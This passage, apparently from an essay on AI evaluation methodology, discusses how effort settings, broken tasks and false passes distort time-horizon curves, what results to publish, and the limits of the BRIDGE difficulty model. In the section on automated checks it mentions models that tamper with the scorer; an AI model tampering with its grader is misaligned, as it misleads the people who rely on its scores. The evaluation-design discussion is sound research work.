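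The effort setting has to change what the model does. If the trained model uses no more tokens at high effort than at default, a low score at both settings doesn't show that it has lost the ability. In that case, the developer could require the model to do a minimum amount of work before submitting an answer. Outside evaluators can often vary the effort setting but rarely have access to the earlier checkpoint, so the full comparison mostly depends on developers.

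A model can easily seem less able than it is when its effort is restricted. Sinha and colleagues found that when large models had to answer immediately, none could chain more than six additions in a turn. Several of these models managed many more when they could write out their reasoning.

Huang and colleagues used part of this design to study training on long tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on runs from their multi-segment tasks and tested it without extended reasoning on two other terminal benchmarks. Success rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on one and from 3.4% to 9.1% on the other. The trained model also beat the original model with extended reasoning turned on. The overall scores don't show whether short and long tasks gained equally, but breaking the same results down by how long each task takes a human would show this with almost no extra work.

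### Broken tasks and false passes

A few broken tasks can distort the short end of the curve. If a model solves 97% of the tasks in a band and 2% are impossible, the impossible tasks account for two thirds of its failures. METR notes that every model's success rate on such a benchmark could level off at 98%, which would make every model's 99% horizon zero.

Auditing only failures on short tasks and successes on long ones favours monotonicity, because the corrections raise success on short tasks and lower it on long ones. This choice seems natural, since false passes matter most on long tasks. In the isotonic example, success was 80% in the short band and 88% in the long band. If reviewers discard five of the ten failed short tasks as broken, success there becomes 40 out of 45, or 89%. If they also reject three long-task successes as cheating, success there falls to 41 out of 50, or 82%. These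 corrections remove the reversal, even though reviewers might have found just as many faults among the short successes and long failures.

Reviewers should check samples of both failures and successes in every task-length band, using the same rules and, where possible, without knowing a task's band. They should remove a broken task from the results of every model, including models that passed it.

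Some of this checking can be automated. Rerunning the reference solution in a fresh environment shows whether a task is still solvable. To look for weak scoring, Huang and colleagues also ran reference solutions with a necessary step removed, and the checks correctly rejected them in 598 of 604 segments. This test catches scorers that accept incomplete work, but not models that tamper with the scorer, so someone still has to read suspicious runs.

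### What to publish

A horizon and its confidence interval don't let readers look for a reversal. They also need:

- the success rate in each length band and kind of work, with the numbers of tasks, families and runs
- the slope, with the base of the logarithm
- the largest rise between neighbouring bands, with an interval that allows for families, even if it isn't significant
- the effort setting, and the tokens, steps and time spent in each band.

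For the isotonic example, the entry on reversals would be "16 minutes to 1 hour: +8 points (−6 to +22)". With results for each task, other researchers could choose different bands or groups.

Effort figures can change how a score is interpreted. In the AgentCE-Bench results, the smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged 284 steps per task and scored 0.6%, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 175 steps and scored 74.7%, so the small model was clearly not failing because it took too few steps. Huang and colleagues list the effort setting next to each score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of tasks at high effort and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44% at medium, so the three-point gap was not measured at equal effort.

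Average effort over all runs can also be misleading. In the same study, a run ended at the first failed segment, so failed runs appear to take little effort. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 26 turns over all runs but 43 over successful ones. Developers should report effort separately for successes and failures and count how many runs gave up, submitted a wrong answer or hit a limit.

### The cost, and whether BRIDGE could reduce it

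METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 diverse tasks per band. That number makes sense because a model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. Five bands would need about 1,500 tasks. Detecting a 10-point reversal takes about 200 per band, which is still far more than METR has.

Long tasks account for most of the hours spent on human timing. Having three people attempt each of 200 eight-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total that Kwa and colleagues used for their study. Three bands of the same size, at 4 minutes, 16 minutes and one hour, would take about 800 hours together. They would also cover the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where there could be a modest, undetected reversal. If the budget allowed only one test, I would use these three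 bands.

AI agents may make the tasks cheaper to write. Huang and colleagues spent about $1.08 per accepted task to generate tasks with an AI agent, not counting evaluation. But their tasks have no human completion times, and tasks from one generator may be so similar that they count as fewer independent tasks.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, offer a way to avoid new human timings. BRIDGE estimates each task's difficulty b from which models solve it, using an item-response model:

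P(success) = σ( a · (θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. BRIDGE then converts difficulty into human time h with a straight line fitted to METR's tasks:

log h = slope · b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in log human time, and each unit of difficulty multiplies the predicted time by about 2.26. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the fastest recorded human time. Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. This could remove the short tasks that models can't do, which are the tasks a test of monotonicity needs.

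Using BRIDGE's predicted times to look for reversals would assume the monotonicity that the test is meant to check, because BRIDGE predicts a task's length from how hard models find it. Suppose a task takes people ten minutes, but models find it as hard as a typical two-hour task. BRIDGE would label it a two-hour task, so the failures would appear at the long end of the plot. If a, which measures how sharply a task separates models, is the same for every task, success has to fall as predicted time rises. Differences in a can still produce bumps in the curve, but these wouldn't show whether models fail tasks that are short for people.

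Estimates that don't use the models' results avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from task descriptions. On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but overestimated the times, which a small sample of human timings could correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, their estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer tasks. Such estimates might be good enough to sort tasks into wide bands before people time some of them, though a language model could also overestimate the time for tasks it finds hard.

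BRIDGE could still help decide which tasks to time people on. A task with a rough estimate of ten minutes and a BRIDGE prediction of two hours could be broken, badly estimated, or short but hard for models. Timing people on such tasks would find candidate reversals with fewer timings. A random sample of other tasks would also need timing, because a set chosen for its disagreements would make reversals look far more common than they are.
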